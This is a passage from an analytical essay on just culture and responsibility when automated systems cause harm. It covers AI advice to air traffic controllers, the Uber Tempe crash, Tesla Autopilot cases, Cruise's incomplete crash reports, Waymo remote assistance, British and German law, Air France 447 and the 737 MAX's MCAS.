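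It may also be difficult to find the engineer who made the mistake. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to AI. Leveson traced nearly all the serious software accidents of the preceding twenty years to flaws in the requirements, which set out what the software should do, rather than to errors in the code. Several people usually write the requirements, and important ones may be missing because each person thought someone else had covered them. If the van's requirements left out people standing beside parked lorries, no programmer wrote a faulty line. It then only makes sense to ask of the whole group, not of one engineer, whether peers could have made the same error.

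Managers are a more difficult case. They also make decisions with incomplete information, and a company learns little about its rosters or budgets if managers hide their misjudgements. The airspace supervisors in Vink's example acted too late partly because nobody had given them enough staff. It would be strange to make allowance for the controller's overload but blame the person above them without considering their circumstances.

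But managers write the disciplinary rules and often apply them, so they can be generous to themselves. They also tend to benefit from the risks they take, for example by earning a bonus for keeping the vans on the road. And a manager's conduct is harder to compare with a peer's, because the company may have only one person in that job.

Just culture should protect managers' honest errors, but somebody outside their chain of command should decide which errors were honest. For the van company's managers, that decision would depend on what they knew. A manager who never received the first fault report because the reporting system lost it made no culpable choice, although whoever built that system should have to explain the loss. A manager who read the report, understood it and kept the vans running to meet a delivery target consciously took a serious risk with other people's lives, which no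 sensible version of just culture protects.

### Companies

A company might ask for the same treatment as its staff. It can argue that it learns from accidents too, and that it will not share its close calls with competitors or regulators if lawyers can use them in court. This is a fair point about information, because the risk of lawsuits discourages sharing, and a warning that stays inside one company, as it did before the TWA crash, does not protect anyone else's staff.

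The reasons for protecting operators apply much less to a company that causes harm, because a company can hire a second engineer to check the first, buy insurance and pay lawyers. It also keeps the profits from its vans, so it is fair for it to pay for the injuries they cause. The law can protect a company's safety reports from use in court while still making the company compensate the people it hurts.

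A company can use "learning, not blame", a policy meant for frightened employees, to protect its share price. If it kept its vans running for four weeks after learning of a fault, it could respond to a crash by promising to learn from it, refusing to discuss individuals and settling with the injured man on condition that he says nothing. Outsiders can often detect this by comparing how the company treats itself with how it treats its staff. It does not have a just culture if it describes its own decision to keep the vans running as a lesson but dismisses the supervisor.

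Dobbe endorses Leveson's statement that blame is the enemy of safety, but he still criticises organisations. His examples include Boeing, whose managers responded to competition by bypassing certain checks on the 737 MAX, and the Dutch authorities, who wrongly accused over 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud with the help of a risk classification system. These families lost money, and some lost their homes. An assurance that everyone involved had learned a lot would rightly not have satisfied them. Dobbe wants people who might be harmed to have a say in how an organisation designs and supervises such a system, which would give them some influence before the damage occurs.

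A company that expects a ruinous fine for a fault has a strong reason to hide it. Regulators can counter this by penalising concealment much more heavily than the fault itself. The van company would then lose less by reporting the first close call and parking its vans than by hoping nobody found out.

### When the operator disagrees with an AI tool

AI tools that give advice create a new problem for just culture. Suppose an AI tool recommends that an air traffic controller turn one aircraft left to keep it clear of another. The advice looks odd to her, and she has about twenty seconds to decide. People will ask why she did not use her own judgement if she follows the advice and it is wrong, or why she ignored the machine if she rejects the advice and it was right.

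Kirwan calls this a double bind in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024). He thinks it will be easy, and possibly unfair, to blame the human in either case. A developer may insist that "the human remains in charge", which Kirwan considers disingenuous if the tool strongly influences what the human does. Certification could make this worse, because once a regulator has declared the tool fit for use, the operator may seem to be the only one left to blame.

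Other aviation writers have also addressed the problem. Baumgartner and Malakis write as working controllers in *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and Franchina writes as a professor of transport law in *Artificial Intelligence and the Just Culture Principle* (2023). *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) is a working paper from IFATCA, the controllers' federation. Dobbe gives no specific rule for AI advice, but his general account of operator error applies to it. Vink's talk covers tools for investigators, not advice to controllers.

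| Source | Following wrong advice | Rejecting advice |
|---|---|---|
| Baumgartner and Malakis | Hard to blame a controller whose employer did not train her to use AI | The same |
| Franchina | Depends partly on whether she had an adequate understanding of how the tool works | Open questions: whether she had a duty to follow it, and by what standard the advice was "correct" |
| Kirwan | Investigators must find out whether the AI made a mistake, which may be impossible | An honest account of her reasons could hurt her in court |
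| IFATCA | Her responsibility should shrink as automation grows and her ability to intervene falls | She should be free not to use the tool until someone settles who is liable |
| Dobbe | Error is a product of the working environment, so change the environment | Operators often have good reasons to depart from the designers' procedure |

The most practical argument concerns training. Under the European definition, a controller with no training in AI can hardly fall below her training when she misjudges its advice. Baumgartner and Malakis conclude that the burden moves to her employer, and that the concerns extend to engineers, testers and other technical staff. They doubt that most controllers could understand the technical terms without a lot of teaching, and IFATCA reports that controllers do not want programming lessons. Controllers probably need only to know the situations in which the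 tool tends to be wrong.

Baumgartner and Malakis believe just culture may need a new definition, while Franchina would keep the principle and change how the law treats AI. He proposes a sliding scale in which the traditional legal tests of intention and causation would still apply when people supervise an AI system or can see how it works, but would be adapted when the system acts by itself or is opaque.

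This proposal leaves an important case unresolved, because a controller who supervises an opaque system falls under both halves of the scale. If the traditional tests apply to her because she is supervising, she can take the blame for a system that nobody understands. The legal test should instead be what she could actually have found out and done in the twenty seconds she had.

IFATCA's positions are also difficult to combine. Its policy is that AI should only support controllers and never replace their decisions, and that controllers' responsibility should fall as automation increases. If the controller really makes every decision, there is little reason to reduce her responsibility. The two positions are consistent only if IFATCA accepts that a person can make the final decision in name while the machine largely determines it. This is quite likely to happen when traffic is heavy.

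Letting controllers choose not to use the tool may protect them less than IFATCA hopes. Kirwan points out that if a tool is optional and an accident happens while it is off, investigators will ask whether it could have prevented the accident. A controller who switches it off because nobody has explained the liability may then have to defend that choice too.

Fear of blame could also undermine human control. Kirwan expects that worried operators may agree with the AI whenever a case is unclear, though he bases his analysis on the judgement of three experts rather than on observed behaviour. A controller who does that no longer provides an independent check. A controller may also leave out of her report that she considered the AI's advice and preferred her own experience, which is information the designers need.

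The company can reduce the problem by studying disagreements that ended harmlessly. Suppose controllers rejected the tool's advice 200 times last year, and later analysis shows that the tool was right in 120 of those cases. A controller who rejects the advice is then wrong 60% of the time. This is a good reason to train her differently, but she was not reckless, particularly if nobody had told her the figure. If the company responds by ordering controllers always to follow the tool, it has taken the decision away from them and should be held responsible for cases like the other 80, in which the tool was wrong.

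Guidance from 2025 and 2026 has been clearer about who should be in charge than about what happens when they make a mistake. In 2025, the EU's aviation safety agency published a proposal on trustworthy AI that, according to IFATCA's *The future of Air Traffic Management*, offers a first approach to liability in air traffic control. In January 2026, de Vos's *AI Must Support, Not Replace* reported on a joint position paper in which European and international pilots' associations insist on human authority over AI.

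Pilots have good reasons to want that authority, but the more firmly their associations insist that a human must always have the final say, the more easily a manufacturer can argue after a crash that the pilot had it.

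## Automated driving: test drivers, car owners and companies

In the first fatal crash of an automated test car, the driver was looking away from the road and probably had enough time to brake. Some blame is therefore fair, which makes her case a harder test of both requirements than the invented example of the van, whose supervisor was paying attention but had too little time.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

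At 9.58 p.m. a modified Volvo that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Its only occupant was Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

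| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | The car is doing 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object, either stationary or moving along the next lane | |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary, then moving along the next lane | |
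| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's path | The software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Steering around it is no longer possible; the software holds back braking for one second |
| 1 | | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | | An alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez turns the wheel |
| 0 | | Impact at 63 km/h |

The software detected Herzberg early enough but never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's movement from its type and previous positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. As she walked steadily across the road, it therefore registered her as a series of new objects, most of them stationary or travelling along the next lane. The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

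Uber had built in the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. After that second, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

The software also limited how quickly braking could build up. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that, within those limits, braking at once would have lowered the impact speed only from 63 km/h to about 56 km/h. The car was physically capable of full braking, which would probably have cut the speed by at least half. So the delay mattered less than the limits on braking and the four seconds of wrong classifications before it.

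The Volvo's own emergency braking could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was on. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's braking on, so it could have solved the problem earlier.

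### What Vasquez could have done

Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said instead that she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee, while the show played on her personal phone on the passenger seat. She had told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but it recorded no input from her at that time. The difference matters in a just culture because an employee who reads work messages while the car is moving is breaking a rule that her employer may have encouraged her to break, whereas nobody at Uber wanted her to watch television. She later pleaded guilty, so no trial tested either account.

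The NTSB calculates that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react. The lower figure is measured from the moment the car came out of a bend, because drivers in a bend do not usually look beyond their own lane. From there, a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. That is only 0.1 seconds longer than the average estimated for the van supervisor. An average attentive driver would therefore have only just stopped in time, and a slower one might have hit Herzberg at a lower speed, but this is still a far better chance than the van supervisor had.

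Herzberg's visibility is less certain. Four days after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague standing in the road with a bicycle, and reported seeing the colleague from 194 metres away. But the officer was driving at 8 km/h and knew what to look for. Visual Expert, a website that analyses the crash, calls the police tests misguided and says the police ignored how much worse people perform when they supervise a self-driving car. This criticism seems fair. The site also argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by describing how badly people supervise automation and then finding that Vasquez caused the crash. That goes too far, because even if people are generally poor supervisors, Vasquez can still have made things much worse by looking away for a third of the trip.

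### What Uber had done

When Vasquez began her training, each test car carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. In the autumn of 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A new tablet made logging easier, but the remaining operator had to look away from the road to use it.

Each car had a camera pointing at the operator, but managers rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones, and the real number was presumably higher. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine, although its policy was to dismiss anyone who used a phone while operating a car. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode, had no reprimands, and had received a performance award.

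Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also managed safety. The unit used motorised dummies to train its operators for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians. Uber's software was not designed to anticipate this hazard, even though its trainers and operators knew about it.

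Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's test operations, emailed executives and lawyers to object to how the company ran the tests, writing that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February (SiliconANGLE, *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash*, 2018). He asked for "a culture rooted in safety" (Fortune, 2018) and wanted a second person back in each car (Leftlane News, *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident*, 2018).

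Miller's figures seem worse than those of the NTSB, which counted 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months. In 33 of these, another vehicle hit the test car. Miller may have included minor damage and accidents during manual driving. Five days is also little time to reorganise a test programme, though it is enough to suspend one. Still, he proposed a measure that Uber adopted after Herzberg's death. Miller did speak up, so protecting people who report problems would not have been enough here.

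### The investigation and the prosecution

The NTSB names the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It lists as contributing causes Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributes to an inadequate safety culture. Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs also contributed.

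The criminal case ended with one person convicted. The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the file to Sheila Polk, county attorney of nearby Yavapai County. In her letter to them, Polk (2019) refers to a very thorough review and finds "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gives no reasons. She also recommends an expert analysis of what the driver would or should have seen. Meyer (2019) reports that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme.

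Polk wrote eight months before the NTSB adopted its report on Uber's safety culture. The local prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer told the court that without a second employee in the car, a crash was only a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez's only job was to watch the road.

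These outcomes are compatible because an investigator can list everything that made a crash more likely, while a prosecutor has to prove that a particular person or company committed a crime, and a poor safety culture is not necessarily a crime. But Newsday describes Vasquez's inattention as the "main cause" that the NTSB found, which shows how easily readers assume that whoever contributed most to a crash is also the most guilty.

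### Control and fairness at Tempe

The car failed the tracking condition. A person in the road is about the strongest reason to brake, but the software could not reliably recognize a pedestrian outside a crosswalk. When it did detect an imminent collision, it still did not respond to the reason to reduce the speed of the impact. Uber relied on Vasquez to respond to the reasons its software missed, but she was not watching the road.

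Somebody at Uber presumably met the lenient version of the tracing condition, since engineers had chosen the braking delay and knew how it worked. But nobody was specifically responsible for assessing the combined effect of switching off the Volvo's automatic braking, delaying Uber's own and removing the second person from the car. Each decision had a technical or commercial reason, but together they left one bored person as the only protection. Uber could have used its camera to see how poor that protection was.

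A just culture would not have protected Vasquez fully. If she was watching television, she knowingly broke a clear, workable and correct rule, which counts as a possible reckless violation in the decision tree from aircraft maintenance. The 18 other offenders show that phone use was a wider problem, but not that most operators did it. Vasquez is only partly an example of a moral crumple zone, because she had enough control to deserve some of the blame.

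Vasquez's managers should have faced the same questions. Disabling Volvo's automatic emergency braking to avoid radar interference may have been an honest engineering judgement. Leaving the cameras unwatched after finding operators on their phones is harder to excuse. Only an inquiry into individual conduct could establish whether any manager consciously disregarded the danger, and Polk's letter does not show whether any of them did. Probation for Vasquez seems defensible to me, but it seems unfair that the public never got a comparable account of her managers' decisions.

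Uber had already made safety changes when it resumed testing in December 2018, more than four years before the guilty plea. Each car now carried two people and had a top speed of 40 km/h. A new camera warned operators who looked away for several seconds and sent a report to their supervisor. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

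### Owners of partly automated cars

A private owner has no employer to train him or check whether he is watching the road. Tesla's Autopilot steers and manages speed while the driver supervises. On 29 December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot left a motorway at Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. According to Newsday, the manslaughter charges against the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, were believed to be the first felony case against someone using a partly automated system. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023.

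Autopilot did not respond to traffic lights at the time, so only the driver could have stopped the car at the red light. A Tesla engineer testified at an early hearing that the car's sensors had detected a hand on the wheel. As in the test-track experiments, a driver could pass the car's check for a hand on the wheel without being ready to act.

The aviation definition of just culture does not fit Aziz Riad's case well, because most owners have no training in their car's automation and a standard based on training would excuse almost anything they did. But anyone with a driving licence knows to stop at a red light, and he could fairly be held responsible for failing to do so. The prosecution did not settle whether other owners also believed that their cars would stop, or what Tesla should have done about that belief.

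In the Benavides case, a civil jury considered the manufacturer's liability as well as the driver's. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was severely injured.

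At the trial, Tesla argued that McGee had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The victims' side argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it was not designed for. In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Tesla has to pay $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter.

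The jury's split comes closer than either criminal case to the principle that responsibility should match control. McGee could have stopped the car or left his phone on the floor, and Tesla could have changed what every car it sold did when a driver stopped watching. A criminal court has to find each defendant guilty or not guilty, whereas the jury could divide fault between them by percentage. The percentages are rough, and another jury might have chosen quite different ones.

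The verdict is not final. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to overturn it in February 2026 because the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, still listed the case as pending in August.

Several outsiders have asked the court to help Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief in which the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia ask the court to throw out the judgment or else cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The punitive damages would then be about $128 million if the court counts only the compensation Tesla owes. WLF's *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to punish.

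The argument with the widest consequences is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's objection to a legal duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. Carmakers need to know in advance what the law requires, and after a crash it is easy to think of a feature that would have prevented it. But when a company sells a new kind of automation, there may be no settled standard yet. If the law requires only what is customary in the industry, the first companies to sell a risky feature also decide how much protection comes with it.

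### Cruise and the missing facts

The robotaxi company Cruise got into more trouble for what it told the authorities about a crash than for the crash itself. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but ran over her. Its software then misidentified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over with the woman underneath it, dragging her about six metres.

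Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but their written reports to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, left it out. In meetings with officials, they tried to play the full video without describing what happened at the end, and connection problems interrupted it. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that the staff had set out to deceive the regulators at those meetings.

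The authorities responded separately:

- California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, citing both safety and misrepresentation.
- The state's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services, settled with Cruise for $112,500 in 2024.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 for the incomplete crash reports.
- Federal prosecutors charged the company with submitting a false report. In November 2024 they agreed to defer the prosecution in return for a $500,000 fine and compliance with safety and reporting conditions.

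The software's mistake might have been an honest error, although the designers should have to explain why the car moved before identifying what it had hit. Leaving the dragging out of a safety report is different, because a just culture offers leniency in exchange for information, and a company that withholds the information has no claim to leniency.

The three payments total about $2.1 million. Cruise's owner, General Motors, had spent more than $10 billion on the business, so fines of this size would hardly deter such a company from hiding a fault. The suspension hurt Cruise far more because it could not run a driverless service in its main market. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, citing cost and competition. The power to withdraw a permit is probably more useful than the power to fine for a regulator that wants honest reports.

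### Remote staff who answer questions

With driverless taxis, the human works in an office instead of the driver's seat. Waymo, which runs the largest American fleet, says its remote assistants do not steer the cars. When the software cannot resolve a situation, the car sends a question with camera images, and an assistant answers it or suggests a path. The software can reject the suggestion.

At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer said that some of these assistants work in the Philippines. The company then told Senator Ed Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. This ratio is feasible only because the assistants do not watch the cars continuously.

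If the car is standing still, an assistant of this kind has minutes instead of seconds to respond, which suits what people can do. But she can help only when the car sends a request. At Tempe the software kept reclassifying Herzberg, and this uncertainty did not make it slow the car. Assistants would therefore have made no difference unless a designer had made that uncertainty trigger a stop.

Remote assistance can also become overloaded. In December 2025 a power cut switched off traffic lights in much of San Francisco. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals, but they also sent so many requests for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stood in the road while they waited. A company with only enough remote staff for an ordinary day will run short of human control in an emergency, when many cars need help at the same time.

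A remote assistant can also make a car less safe. According to a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus in January 2026 and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus's warning signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. To apply the substitution test, investigators would have to show other assistants the same images for the same length of time and count how many answered correctly. They should also ask why a single answer was enough to set the car moving.

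Tesla put an employee in the front passenger seat for its first robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025. The employee could stop the car but had no steering wheel or pedals. Someone in that position has less control than Vasquez had, so it would be unfair to hold them to the standard of a driver.

### How laws divide control and blame

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines the driver's responsibility most clearly. If a car is officially authorised to drive itself, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the feature is on. She is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from the way the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. She must still be fit to drive, and she remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car asks her to take over and she doesn't, her immunity ends once the transition period is over.

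Companies take on the corresponding duties. An authorised company must ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally, and a licensed operator must oversee journeys that have no user-in-charge. The Act makes it a crime to give the regulator false safety information or withhold it, and a more serious crime if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. A case like Cruise's in Britain could therefore lead to charges against senior managers as well as the company.

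The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future harm, without establishing blame or liability. Their role is similar to that of aviation safety investigators. But the Act does not create the protected reporting that aviation employees have, so a remote assistant who admits a mistake to her employer has no comparable protection.

The British government opened a route for pilot passenger services in 2026 but planned to have the full scheme working only in the second half of 2027. Until then, a British driver who supervises a car remains its driver in law. Even with the immunity, the courts will face a difficult case when a user-in-charge grabs the wheel without being asked because she thinks the car is about to hit someone. She becomes the driver again and may be held responsible for a manoeuvre she had half a second to plan.

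German law has covered driverless vehicles in approved areas since 2021. It requires a "technical supervisor", a qualified person who can switch the vehicle off and approve manoeuvres it proposes, but doesn't have to watch it constantly. If the vehicle cannot continue safely, it must stop by itself. The owner must buy insurance that also covers the supervisor's liability. The supervisor's job suits human abilities better than the one Uber gave its test driver, since nobody expects the supervisor to brake within two seconds. However, the law does not specify how many vehicles one supervisor may handle, or how a court should judge a supervisor who approves a bad manoeuvre based on a poor camera image.

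American federal rules focus on collecting information about crashes. Since 2021, NHTSA has ordered companies to report certain crashes in which an automated system was active within 30 seconds of the impact. It narrowed some of the requirements in June 2025. For driverless systems, companies must report the most serious crashes and those involving pedestrians or cyclists within five days. The order was the basis for NHTSA's case against Cruise. But it doesn't cover close calls, and companies can ask to keep their descriptions of events confidential, so competitors may not learn what went wrong. It also doesn't protect operators who report their mistakes or establish who pays for those mistakes.

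After the Tempe crash, the NTSB asked for companies to submit safety plans before testing on public roads and for NHTSA to evaluate them. At the time, only 16 developers had submitted a voluntary safety report, while 62 had permits to test in California alone. Crash reports can help prevent later crashes, but an evaluation before testing might have led someone to question why Uber put only one operator in the car and disabled its automatic emergency braking.

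The planned UN regulation on automated driving systems comes closer to this. Unlike UN Regulation 157, it would cover automated driving in general. Manufacturers would need an audited safety management system and a safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough. They would also have to monitor their cars in use and report problems. A UN working party approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the forum that adopts vehicle regulations, for a vote in June. Under the treaty, a new regulation takes effect about six months after countries receive formal notice, so this one could not apply before the end of 2026.

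The regulation would govern vehicle approval and leave criminal and civil liability to each country. A carmaker could therefore sell the same car with the same safety case in two countries, and after the same kind of crash, the person in the driving seat could have immunity in one country and face prosecution in the other.

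## Aviation: pilots, controllers and manufacturers

Airline pilots have advantages that the drivers in Tempe and Key Largo lacked. They practise emergencies in simulators, usually have minutes instead of seconds to respond, and work under international rules that separate safety investigations from trials. People who want other industries to adopt human control or a just culture therefore often point to aviation. Yet in three of aviation's worst accidents, trained people and an automated system worked against each other.

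### Four minutes over the Atlantic

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructs the flight from recorders found on the sea floor almost two years later. The Airbus A330 measured its speed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face into the airflow. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes at nearly 11,000 metres. The captain had gone to rest eight minutes earlier, leaving two co-pilots in charge, and the less experienced one was flying.

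When the speed readings stopped agreeing, the autopilot switched off and the flight computers changed to a mode that no longer protects the aircraft from stalling. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects. The co-pilot who is flying says "I have the controls" and raises the nose |
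| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display works again |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds. The co-pilot sets full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 50 metres per second, and the stall warning stops |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea |

The original fault lasted about a minute at most. In that time the co-pilot made the aircraft climb at up to 2,100 metres per minute, and it lost speed. His colleague noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose a little, but not enough.

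BEA can only suggest why the pilot kept raising the aircraft's nose. He may have thought the aircraft was flying too fast. The crossbars on his display, which show pilots where to point the nose, kept disappearing and coming back, and sometimes indicated that he should pull up. A different alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began, so he may not have registered the stall warning.

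The design of the stall warning made matters worse. The computers discard the readings of the wing's angle when the measured speed is below 60 knots, and the warning stops without them. It therefore stopped when the aircraft was deeply stalled and started again when the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose. At least twice, he seems to have responded by raising the nose again.

The pilot had his hands on the controls almost at once, which was an excellent takeover by the measure most takeover experiments use. But he lacked situation awareness, and his training had given him little to build it from. Neither co-pilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, or using the procedure for unreliable speed readings there.

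The substitution test gives a mixed result for the pilot. Other crews had repeatedly failed to use the same procedure when their probes iced up, and many had doubted the stall warning. But apparently none of them had strayed far from their flight path, so his sharp climb was unusual. The climb still seems to be an honest error by the European definition, because his airline had not prepared him for the situation.

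Manufacturers and regulators had assumed that any crew would first steady the aircraft and then find the right procedure. The BEA concludes that a crew can fail at both if it suddenly stops understanding the situation, and calls this a limit of the current safety model.

Nobody had noticed from pilots' reports that crews were not using the procedure that was supposed to keep passengers safe until new probes were fitted. Crews often described incidents too vaguely for anyone to analyse them, and the regulator received so many reports of varying seriousness that it had trouble sorting them. Airbus, Air France and the regulators treated icing mainly as a technical fault. New probes were on the way, and the first Air France aircraft received them on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

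### Two verdicts on the same crash

In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, although they remained liable in civil law (Bir, 2026). The court accepted that the companies had been careless but found no certain causal link between their carelessness and the crash.

On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeal court convicted both Airbus and Air France. Boursorama's *Crash du Rio-Paris* summarises the court's reasoning. Under French case law, a company can be guilty if its fault contributed to a death, even if that fault was not the only cause. The appeal judges said the lower court had examined the pilots' actions but not the chain of causes that led to them. By the day of the crash, Airbus knew of 20 icing incidents at high altitude, but it had underestimated how serious they were and had not properly informed the airlines. Air France had given its pilots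 no relevant training for handling several failures at once, and had paid too little attention to crews who had been through similar incidents.

ETV Bharat's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the presiding judge as saying that "nothing can be held against" the pilots. The court did not rule out pilot error, so it separated error from blame, as a just culture does.

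The appeal court's view of causation is more convincing. If every contributor to an accident could escape guilt by pointing to the others, large organisations would almost never be found guilty. But the court also called the two companies "solely and entirely responsible", which is hard to reconcile with BEA's findings. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, had examined the icing incidents and decided not to make new probes mandatory, and the pilots' training had met the legal requirements. The regulators, who were not on trial, also had some control.

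The companies blame the pilots. Airbus emphasised what it called the pilots' erratic behaviour and flawed decisions during the stall, and its lawyer said the ruling had nothing to do with "justice, the law, or safety". Both companies have appealed to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, so the convictions are not final. In a statement reported in Boursorama's *Condamnées en appel pour le crash Rio-Paris*, Air France notes that the courts had twice before dismissed its criminal liability.

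Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, a total of less than €2,000 for each person killed. A Paris court imposed the same fine on the Spanish airline Swiftair on 28 September 2026 for a 2014 crash in the Sahel that killed 116 people, according to France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026). Fines this small cannot deter an aircraft manufacturer, though the publicity might.

Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son on Flight 447, wants the executives of the time in prison, the American broadcaster WTOP reports. French law makes that difficult. Since 2000 it has required a serious fault to convict a person who caused a death only indirectly, while ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company. This resembles a just culture in being more lenient towards individuals than organisations. Marinho objects that the leniency also covers people who had years to act.

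### The software missing from the manual

The co-pilots of Flight 447 at least knew their aircraft had a stall warning, whereas the pilots of the first Boeing 737 MAX to crash did not know about the software pushing its nose down.

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To make it feel like the older model, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail. It could do this for about ten seconds, and start again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

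Bergstra and Burgess (2019), in *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair*, collect the public information about the design of MCAS. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS acted on only one of them, even if the other gave a very different reading. Pilots of the older 737 could stop a runaway stabiliser by pulling back on the control column, while on the MAX they had to cut power to the stabiliser's motors. Boeing had promised airlines that their pilots would need no simulator training for the new model. Because pilots supposedly did not need to know about MCAS, Boeing saw little reason to warn them when the two sensors disagreed.

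The engineer John McDermid argues in the University of York's *Accidental autonomy* (2019) that MCAS was in effect an autonomous system, though Boeing may never have thought of it as one. MCAS fails the tracking condition because, although a stall is a good reason to lower the nose, the system lowered it in response to one sensor's reading, whether or not the aircraft was close to stalling.

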